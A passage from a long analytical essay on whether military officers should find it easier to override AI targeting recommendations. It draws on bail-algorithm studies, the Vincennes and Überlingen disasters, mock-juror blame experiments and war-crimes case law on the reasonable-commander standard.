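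Most of these proposals deal with effort and time, and do little to change who gets blamed. Talbert's one-sentence rationale might help with blame if the headquarters kept it on file. An officer who had recorded a reason for approving a strike would find it harder to say afterwards that they had simply followed the best tool available.

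## The view that easier refusal would do more harm than good

Making refusal easier also makes it easier for officers who are wrong to refuse. If a headquarters cut the paperwork for refusals and stopped asking who had held up a strike, its officers would catch more of the system's mistakes, but they would also reject more of its good advice. People who hold this view expect rejecting that advice to do more harm than the mistakes would have done.

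The case against easier refusal is strongest when the AI advises holding fire. A rule that made every override easier would also protect a commander who strikes despite the AI's warning that a family has moved into the building.

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. American commanders there then received clearer authority to fire without waiting to be attacked. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 likewise treats slowness as a danger.

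Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a commander who keeps to a slower or less discriminating human process, when a more precise AI-enabled one is available, accepts avoidable harm in order to feel innocent. But he also calls trusting an algorithm without questioning it a failure of command. He would put most of the checks before an operation, in testing, legal review and limits on use, because a last-second override may be impractical at high speed.

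The effect of making refusal easier depends largely on whether people can tell good advice from bad. If a system is right more often than the officers who doubt it, most of their overrides will be mistakes. The West Point cadets' apparent rejection of correct advice is weak evidence on this, but a study of American courts provides much stronger evidence.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

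After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. They could override the algorithm, and did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention.

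Counting bad outcomes would not show who overrode well, because a lenient judge takes more chances without necessarily being worse at assessing risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead. Their measure was a simple difference:

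*Effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released at the same rate*

A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm but was stricter or more lenient would score zero. A positive score means the judge's own ranking made decisions less accurate.

The second rate is hard to measure because some people the algorithm would have released were in jail and could not miss court. But the shift rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results came close to showing how that whole group would behave. For each score, the researchers plotted defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release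 everyone.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although the margin of error runs from about 42% to 97%. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

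The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To see why, Angelova and colleagues split the judges roughly into a stronger and a weaker group, with the stronger group including anyone who had more than a 10% chance of having at least matched the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information available to it in much the same way. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

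The groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked:

- Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as posing a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.
- Stronger judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, while weaker ones relied more on money bail.
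- When an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges did not measurably change theirs.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones also reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race.

An officer's veto is probably most valuable when the officer knows something relevant that the system does not. For example, a liaison officer may have heard that displaced families moved into a school the night before. But the weaker judges also had extra information, and using it made their decisions worse. An officer shaken by an ambush the day before could overreact to it, much as those judges overreacted to a violent arrest.

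The study is strong evidence that people override badly when they are free to do so, but weaker evidence for making refusal difficult. Good and bad judges overrode at similar rates, so a burden on every override might have discouraged both equally. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for everyone. They suggest teaching judges which extra facts matter and giving them regular feedback on the people they released.

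Results in other fields are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes crew shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The official investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system.

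According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's Aegis system collected accurate data, but the crew misread it. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the coast. The identification supervisor then saw a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the supervisor's equipment was still pointed there after the airliner had moved on. In the last minute or so, crew members reported the aircraft descending towards the ship, although Aegis data showed it climbing throughout.

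The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, and his air-warfare officer asked him to, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He fired at about 10 miles. He had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The released report describes no machine recommendation to fire or hold fire, so on the available evidence the crew had no system advice to override. The air-warfare officer said he himself had made the recommendation to the captain. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that this remained a human judgment. The section on combat systems doctrine is blank in the public version, however, so an automatic rule could have played some part.

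The case still offers some support for relying on machines. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the final false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that because the aircraft was still closing on the ship and had not answered repeated warnings.

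But the false F-14 code had also appeared on a display, so trusting the equipment would not have been enough to avoid the mistake. Some people also doubted that the aircraft was hostile. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up to say that it might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, an operator judged it a civilian flight and its captain considered it no threat. If the crew of the Vincennes had found it easier to press such doubts, they might not have shot down the airliner.

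Crist issued the air-warfare officer a private letter of censure for failing to check the reports, but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn. Nobody faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The collision over Überlingen

In another aviation disaster, a crew did go against a machine's instruction. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

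On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders and air traffic control tapes. A controller told the Tu-154 crew to descend. They had already started when TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed them to climb, but the controller repeated his order and they kept descending. The 757 crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The planes collided, and BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, records 71 deaths.

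Albright (2012) argues in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that Americans were unfair to blame the Tu-154 pilots. American regulations already required pilots to obey TCAS over a controller, but international regulations did not specify which should prevail. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators also criticised this ambiguity, which had led countries to interpret the rules differently. Two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had nearly collided in similar circumstances the year before the Ueberlingen collision.

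According to the investigators' report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system allows only one response to a TCAS instruction, which is to follow it. International rules now require pilots to follow the instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rules therefore made this kind of refusal harder, for good reason.

The rule that pilots must follow TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, works partly because each instruction is safe only if the other crew also obeys. A pilot who overrides TCAS may fly into the path of a crew that followed it. In targeting, one unit's refusal could expose another during a coordinated assault, but a commander who removes a building from a target list does not usually make someone else's correct decision dangerous.

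False alarms also do much less harm in the air. A crew that obeys a mistaken TCAS instruction has usually just climbed or descended unnecessarily, while an officer who obeys a mistaken targeting recommendation may kill the people in the building. The closest military equivalent to a TCAS instruction is therefore a warning to hold fire, since obeying a false one usually means only a delayed strike or a lost target. The comparison fails when a ship is under missile attack, because holding fire could let the missile sink it.

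### From courts and cockpits to targeting

Collision avoidance is also a narrow task that engineers can test repeatedly. The system only has to change the height of two aircraft, and it is clear afterward whether they passed safely. A targeting system may have to work out who someone is, whether they are still fighting, and who else is in the house with them.

Armed forces would struggle to repeat the bail study. Angelova and colleagues say their method requires decision-makers to receive cases more or less at random and to have a known, measurable objective. Commanders do not receive targets at random, and they have to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, with no common unit for measuring the two. Unlike courts, which learn whether a released defendant returns, armed forces often never learn whether a recommendation was right.

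A force could still test part of the process by assigning proposed targets to analysts at random, recording which ones they rejected, and comparing their judgments with intelligence that arrived later. This would help show whether the analysts' doubts improved identification, but not whether a commander was right to think that an attack would kill too many civilians.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose officers reviewing 1,000 recommendations wrongly reject 30 good ones but stop one that would have hit a shelter with 200 people inside. Their refusals lower accuracy, because they add 30 errors and prevent only one, but they may still save lives overall, depending on what the 30 surviving targets go on to do.

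Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges were accepting extra minor misconduct to prevent serious crimes. When they weighted offences by social cost, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, and results for violent offences alone were similar. But they used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, so they counted every offence against a person, even murder, as assault. The check is therefore a poor guide to very rare, very harmful mistakes.

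This view is most convincing for warnings to hold fire, especially when the system has a good record of detecting civilians, and much less convincing for recommendations to strike. A headquarters could therefore make recommendations to strike easy to refuse and warnings about civilians hard to dismiss.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to seven points:

- Blame: whether a failed override hurts an officer more than an equally bad decision to follow the system.
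- Law: how far the duty to verify targets protects an officer who refuses, and whether the system's advice helps to excuse one who obeys.
- Career: whether superiors will hold it against an officer for rejecting a tool they want people to use.
- Rank: whether juniors will voice their doubts and seniors will listen.
- Interface design: how much effort a refusal should take, and whether that should depend on what the system recommends.
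- Past record: whether a long run of good advice justifies trusting the next recommendation or makes people stop checking.
- Tempo: whether taking time to check saves more lives than it costs.

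## Who is blamed when an officer overrides advice that proves right

When an officer rejects a recommendation that turns out to be right, the log makes the mistake look worse because it shows that the correct answer was on the screen. The same log helps an officer who follows a wrong recommendation, since it shows that the machine made the mistake too. Researchers have measured whether people judge these two mistakes differently, though mostly with doctors and judges.

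### How sure an officer has to be

The blame threshold for any officer who thinks only of self-protection follows from a short formula. Let *B1* be the blame for an override that proves wrong, *B2* the blame for following advice that proves wrong, and *p* the officer's own estimate of the chance that the system is wrong. The officer will override when *p* × *B2* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B1*, which happens when:

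*p > B1 / (B1 + B2)*

Equal blame gives the 50% threshold, and three times as much blame for a failed override gives 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%.

Suppose that bombing the wrong building would do four times as much harm as sparing a real command post. An officer who cares only about reducing harm should then refuse a strike the system recommends once the chance of error passes 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. A self-protecting officer with a 75% threshold would approve strikes with a chance of error between 20% and 75%, even though, by the officer's own estimate, approving them would do more expected harm than refusing.

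If the system instead warns against a strike, overriding it means bombing the building. The harm threshold is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, so an officer with a 75% blame threshold would behave almost correctly. Unequal blame therefore does much more damage when the machine recommends a strike than when it recommends restraint.

These ratios are invented, but the model shows what to look for in the evidence, which is how *B1* compares with *B2*.

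### Rejecting a machine that was right

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a malpractice case. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions an AI had flagged the abnormality, and in others the AI had missed it too. Some participants were also told how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the design, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the detailed results.

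| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "all clear" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share who sided with the patient can serve as a proxy for blame because it approximates the radiologist's chance of losing the case. The threshold is 59% for the brain bleed, or 72.9 ÷ (72.9 + 50.0), and 55% for the cancer. Blame was therefore unequal, but by much less than three to one.

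The inequality arose mainly because jurors penalized the radiologist for contradicting a correct AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, jurors sided with the patient slightly less often than when there was no AI, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.33). Hay expected that AI would come to shield people who follow it, but these jurors gave the radiologist little or no such protection.

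Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain bleed case. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think AI is "magic" and never wrong. But the information also reduced blame for radiologists who had agreed with the AI, so the threshold barely moved. It was still 59% for the bleed and rose to 56% for the cancer. If an armed force published its targeting system's error rates to protect officers who refuse, officers might have less to fear overall, but refusal might be no safer relative to approval.

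A doctor who misses a bleed is like an officer who refuses a target that turns out to be real and later attacks someone. The experiment did not include a case comparable to civilians being killed on bad advice, which in radiology would be a patient harmed by treatment after a false alarm. If people blame a doctor less for acting on a false alarm than for missing a bleed, the true threshold for rejecting a flag is above 59%. Acting on a false alarm does much more harm in war, so people could also blame an officer more for it.

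*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that varied both what the AI recommended and whether the doctor followed it. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. In the scenario, a doctor was treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

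*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. The researchers also presented the case to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a colleague was at fault.

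| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Gave the larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Gave the larger dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which the seven-point scale rules out.)

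Among doctors who gave the same dose, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose they gave. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68. By 2023 the AI's agreement added 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication, and the four ratings do fall in the same order, but the effect of the AI's agreement was about two-thirds smaller. The two surveys worded the rating slightly differently, so attitudes may not have changed that much.

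Of the groups in these studies, the German physicians are the closest to officers judging a fellow officer. On average, their ratings were about two-thirds of a point more lenient than the American public's. They rated a doctor who rejected the AI's advice 0.72 points lower than one who accepted it when the AI recommended the standard dose, but rated the two about equally when it recommended the unusual dose.

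Military procedure probably works like standard care in medicine. Officers who reject an unusual recommendation and follow normal procedure instead may have little to fear from their peers. An officer who departs from both the recommendation and normal procedure is in a much weaker position, even with a good reason, such as a source's warning, which the usual checks would have missed.

### What makes a refusal easier to defend

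Officers may also be blamed less if somebody has explicitly told them that the decision is theirs. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested this in *AI in the Sky* with a scenario based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing. A child then enters the blast zone, and the drone pilot either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

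In one of the three studies, which had 556 participants, people blamed the pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap fell to 8.5 points in a version where the pilot first checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide. This drop could be due to chance (p = .07), so the result is suggestive and needs repeating.

Most participants wanted the strike to go ahead despite the danger to the child, which explains why cancelling drew more blame than launching, but not why the gap was smaller for the pilot with full authority. Malle and colleagues think people saw the ordinary pilot as part of a chain of command, so launching looked like obeying orders and cancelling looked like defying them.

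Their first study, with 720 participants, had similar results. Among those judging the human pilot, 26% thought it wrong to cancel and 15% thought it wrong to launch. When an AI or an autonomous drone made the decision, the pattern reversed, with 20% thinking it wrong to cancel and 28% thinking it wrong to launch. But these figures exclude many participants who rejected the idea that a machine could make a moral decision, including about half of those who read about the drone.

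In this story, human commanders gave the approval and no AI advised the pilot, so the study measures blame for going against superiors. It applies most directly to a recommendation that a commander has already endorsed, and much less to a name on a list that nobody has yet put forward. An analyst who drops a doubtful target before anyone senior has backed it probably risks less blame than a pilot who cancels the strike.

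The finding also suggests an easy way to protect officers from blame. A general who tells a subordinate "this one is your decision" before a strike may protect the subordinate better than a directive that gives every commander a veto. In Malle's experiment, the pilot could cancel in both versions, but in only one could the pilot point to a conversation in which the commanders had agreed to accept either choice.

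Another protection is to form a judgment before seeing the machine's. In a follow-up to the radiology experiment, 282 mock jurors read the same brain bleed case. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that in both versions the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleeding. In one version the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other the radiologist read it both before and after seeing it.

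The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient after the single read, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double read. In the earlier experiment, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI. The comparison between experiments is rough because the participants were different, but the double read seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

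The jurors may have been impressed that the radiologist looked twice, or that the radiologist had formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, a limitation stated in the abstract. If the early opinion made the difference, Talbert's proposal to hide the confidence score until an analyst has recorded a judgment would also give analysts a dated record showing that they had examined the evidence themselves, which they could produce if an override went wrong.

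Double reading would help an analyst who can look at the images and messages. It would help a commander less, since commanders usually first hear of a target after the system and staff have picked it. Double reading also takes longer, and people who are afraid to disagree may protect themselves in other ways. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He said this fear leads to unnecessary follow-up tests for patients. A targeting officer has no such harmless way to comply, because the recommended next step may be to drop a bomb.

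### How much cover following the machine provides

Other experiments found hardly any difference in blame between following a machine and overriding it. The strongest are in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. The judge had decided alone, followed an algorithm that recommended probation, or overruled one that recommended prison. Other versions replaced the algorithm with an experienced probation officer, or included both.

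This is close to a direct test of asymmetric blame, since the judge's decision and the death are the same in every version. In two American samples totaling about 2,800 people, participants blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for overruling it than for deciding alone. The difference between following and overruling was not statistically significant, and blame did not clearly depend on whether the advice came from a person or a machine. In a third sample of 1,423 people, neither following nor overruling the algorithm had a significant effect on blame. In the model's terms, *B1* and *B2* were about equal and the threshold was about 50%.

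Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to do the job. "They hold the office," one wrote. Ozer and colleagues estimate that, in the third sample, this feeling accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing with the algorithm, although they warn that the estimate is fragile. People may well expect the same of a military commander, whose job is to take responsibility for decisions.

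The radiologists' case may differ because the bleed was already on the scan. The AI had detected it, so it was easy to believe that a careful radiologist would have too. The judge and the algorithm were both predicting what a driver would do later, and a reasonable prediction can turn out wrong. If this is the reason, an officer who wrongly rejects the identification of a command post should expect more blame than one who wrongly rejects a forecast of where an enemy unit will go, though none of these experiments tested that.

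Participants with the most trust in experts also assigned the judge about 33% more blame for overruling the algorithm than those with the least. Most participants, however, did not trust experts enough to blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm than for deciding alone. An officer's reviewers may include superiors who campaigned for the system or rely on it every day, and they may resemble the trusting minority more than the average member of the public.

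Two smaller results also count against the idea that people are blamed less when AI is involved. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when someone followed selfish advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser, a difference of about two points. They punished the person who followed the advice equally in both cases. On this evidence, advice from software protects an officer from blame no better than advice from a captain on the staff. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* tested a military story in the United States, Japan and Germany and found that people held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. That result covers the whole team, so the human working with the robot could still have been given a smaller share of the responsibility.

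By contrast, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that people can place some of the blame on machines. In three survey experiments with a representative American sample, they described a mistake that killed civilians and varied how much of the work a human or a machine controlled. Participants blamed the drone operator less as the machine's autonomy increased.

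These experiments varied who was in control, not whether operators followed or rejected advice. With decision support, a human approves every strike, so the officer is probably near the end of the scale where operators get the most blame. The result still suggests that an officer who wants to avoid blame for civilian deaths has an awkward incentive to let the machine do more, so they can say afterwards that they had little left to decide.

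### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Survey participants say how much they would blame someone, but an officer acts on the blame he or she expects. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) shows how real decision-makers changed their behaviour when a recommendation might shield them from blame. She studied about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013.

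Before June 2011, a court officer phoned a judge soon after an arrest and described the case. The officer could also pass on a risk level, based on a checklist that scored the defendant from 0 to 24. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. The judge then decided in a few minutes whether to demand money for the defendant's release.

In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for people at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

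Albright compared two explanations of how a recommendation might affect judges. If it only conveys information, the law should have had no effect on judges' decisions, because they could already hear the risk level. If it also protects judges from blame when a released defendant misbehaves, they should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

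The results matched the second pattern. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from about 31% to about 46%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Part of that increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among marginal cases, those just below the cut-off for high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though their risk level gave judges no new information.

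Albright told the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's magazine that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). The results fit that explanation, but some judges may instead have complied because they thought they should respect what the legislature wanted. Albright observed decisions and did not measure blame, so she cannot rule this out.

Her findings can be true even if Ozer and colleagues are right that the public gives judges no such protection. Judges may overestimate how much protection they will get, or worry less about the average citizen than about a few hostile critics, especially in an election year. Officers may also follow a machine to avoid blame that their superiors would never have assigned. If so, showing officers how superiors have treated failed overrides would help, provided the record was reassuring.

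Kentucky also shows that recommendations can make restraint easier. Releasing someone without bail was the choice that could embarrass a judge, and more judges made it once a recommendation supported it. A targeting system that only proposes strikes can support only the decision to strike. An officer who holds back because the collateral damage estimate looks too high is relying on their own judgment of that estimate. If the system explicitly recommended holding fire above a certain estimate, the officer would have the same information but could also cite the recommendation afterwards.

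### Refusals that leave no proof

Besides being unequal, blame can fall only on mistakes that people find out about. In bail cases, everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can ever show that a defendant kept in jail would have behaved well if released. Albright's model includes this difference. In it, a judge is penalized for visible mistakes, which never include jailing a harmless person.

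Suppose an officer cancels a recommended strike on a house. If militants were inside, they may attack a patrol the next day, and investigators may trace them back to the house the officer spared. If a family was inside, nothing happens, and the officer has no evidence of having saved their lives, because headquarters can't easily tell a harmless family from militants who have not attacked yet.

A wrong strike is easier to detect than a wrong jailing because it leaves bodies and rubble, and relatives and journalists may ask questions. But the dead cannot show that they were harmless, and the army may go on listing them as militants. Suppose a wrong strike and a wrong cancellation would bring equal blame if discovered, but headquarters learns of 60% of wrong cancellations and only 20% of wrong strikes. An officer who wanted to minimise expected blame would then cancel a strike only if at least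 75% sure it was wrong, since 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Even if every reviewer was fair, the officer would need to be as sure as if a wrong cancellation brought three times the blame.

Officers could also face more blame for approving a mistaken strike than for cancelling a justified one. Most spared militants will never commit an attack that anyone can trace to one cancelled strike, while a missile that hits a hospital can become international news within hours. Which mistake draws more blame probably depends on the target and the place. A mistaken strike on a single house where reporters cannot go may carry very little risk of discovery.

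The same problem prevents officers from earning credit for good refusals. Let *C* be the credit for a refusal that proves right, measured in the same units as blame. The threshold becomes:

*p > B1 / (B1 + B2 + C)*

Suppose an officer receives three units of blame for wrongly overriding advice and one for wrongly following it. An officer trying to minimize blame would then override only if the advice was more than 75% likely to be wrong. Two units of credit for a correct override would lower that threshold to 50%, fully offsetting the unequal blame. But the officer can receive that credit only if somebody finds out that the override was right.

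The experiments on doctors and judges do not show how large this credit might be. In all of them, a patient has been harmed or a pedestrian killed, and participants judge who was at fault. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's real risk also depends on how likely the harm was, and that a doctor who is confident the advice is wrong may avoid a lawsuit by rejecting it. None of their participants judged a doctor whose refusal had saved the patient. If people praise such refusals warmly, these studies overstate the penalty for overriding. If people barely notice them, *C* is close to zero and the basic model holds.

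A headquarters could identify some correct refusals by keeping rejected targets on file and checking them against later intelligence. If a supposed command post proved to be a clinic, the officer who refused to strike it would get written credit. This would work better for buildings than for people, whose loyalties and activities can change after the decision. It would also expose mistaken refusals, so officers might not welcome it unless they trusted the people reading the file.

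### Asking the people who judge officers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, often recruited online. In their first study, Malle and colleagues paid participants 35 cents for a task that took three and a half minutes. An officer's reviewers are usually senior officers who know the work, may know the officer, and may have approved the system themselves. The results from German physicians suggest that professionals forgive each other more readily than outsiders do, but a doctor reading about a stranger has no stake in the outcome, while a superior whose own operation failed because of a refusal does.

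In the civilian evidence, overriding a correct machine sometimes attracts more blame than following a wrong one, but the measured gap implies thresholds for overriding of about 50% to 60%, well below the hypothetical 75%. A gap of that size would rarely stop an officer who was almost sure that a target was wrong. It could matter a good deal when the officer had serious doubts and little time to resolve them, particularly if a wrong strike was unlikely to be discovered.

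Armed forces could find out whether their own gap is larger by asking colonels and generals who evaluate other officers to rate the officers described in short case files. Researchers would randomly vary whether the system recommended striking or holding fire, whether the officer followed the recommendation, and whether the decision proved right, which makes eight versions. In four of them the officer's decision would be correct, and these would include the successful refusals that the malpractice and probation experiments left out.

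The radiology follow-up needed about 140 people per version to detect a difference of 22 percentage points. Eight versions would require more than 1,100 senior officers if each read only one file, which is probably too many to recruit. Lushenko's war college survey showed each officer nine descriptions, and a few hundred officers might be enough with a similar design. But officers who read several files may guess the study's purpose and try to appear fair.

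Targeting logs could provide evidence about real decisions. If the Israeli army did lower Lavender's threshold on days when it needed more targets, as one officer told Abraham, the system could have recommended one person as a target but not another with the same score, depending on the day. As in Kentucky, researchers with access to the logs could compare how officers treated people with the same score with and without a recommendation. They would need to account for the extra pressure on days when the army lowered the threshold, which could have increased approvals by itself.

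The logs would show how a recommendation affects officers' decisions, but not whether fear of blame is the reason. The gunner experiment that the Australian Army Research Centre published can't show this either, because researchers watched trainees decide whether to shoot but no superior reviewed the decisions afterwards. A headquarters exercise could add that review. After an officer refused a recommendation, the organisers would tell a randomly chosen half of the evaluators that the target had been real, and the other half that it had been a clinic. Both groups would then grade the officer for the same decision, made on the same information. The organisers would have to discard those grades before they reached anyone's personnel file.

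## What the law asks of a commander who follows or declines AI advice

The mock jurors who judged the radiologists knew that the AI had turned out to be right. Courts that apply the law of armed conflict are supposed to ignore such hindsight. They use the reasonable commander standard, which asks what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available at the time. The standard grew out of a few judgments and the treaty rules on planning attacks, all of which predate AI targeting.

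### Where the standard comes from

In the autumn of 1944 Finland made peace with the Soviet Union, and a German army under General Lothar Rendulic retreated into northern Norway. Expecting Soviet troops to follow, Rendulic removed the people of Finnmark province and destroyed its villages, bridges and ports. The pursuit he feared largely failed to come. American judges at Nuremberg, ruling in 1948 in what became known as the Hostages case, accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him of it. He had known that the enemy had ships and land routes available, and cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. On those facts, the judges held, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was urgent. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. (The same judges convicted him of other crimes.)

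The judges were much less forgiving of ignorance that a commander could have cured. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded in occupied Yugoslavia and Greece, could not plead that he was unaware of unlawful killings that his subordinates had reported to his headquarters. The judges said that a commanding general who receives inadequate reports has to demand better ones and cannot use his failure to ask as a defence. List was governing a territory, which is a wider responsibility than approving one strike, so the ruling applies to targeting only by analogy. Even so, similar reasoning might prevent a commander who reads a confidence score, but never opens the evidence behind it, from pleading ignorance of that evidence.

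The modern wording comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The Hostages judges had put more weight on honesty. An officer who sincerely trusts a machine may pass a test of honesty but fail the Galić test if information contradicting the machine's advice was available.

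In Galić, the tribunal also held that attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker acts wilfully, which includes recklessness but not negligence. A reckless attacker accepts the possibility that the victims are civilians and goes ahead. On that definition, a commander who approves a strike on a clinic after misreading the screen is negligent, while one who approves it thinking the building may well be a clinic is reckless. The tribunal's summary of *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) cites Germany's declaration that judges should assess such decisions without hindsight.

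### A legal duty to refuse or delay

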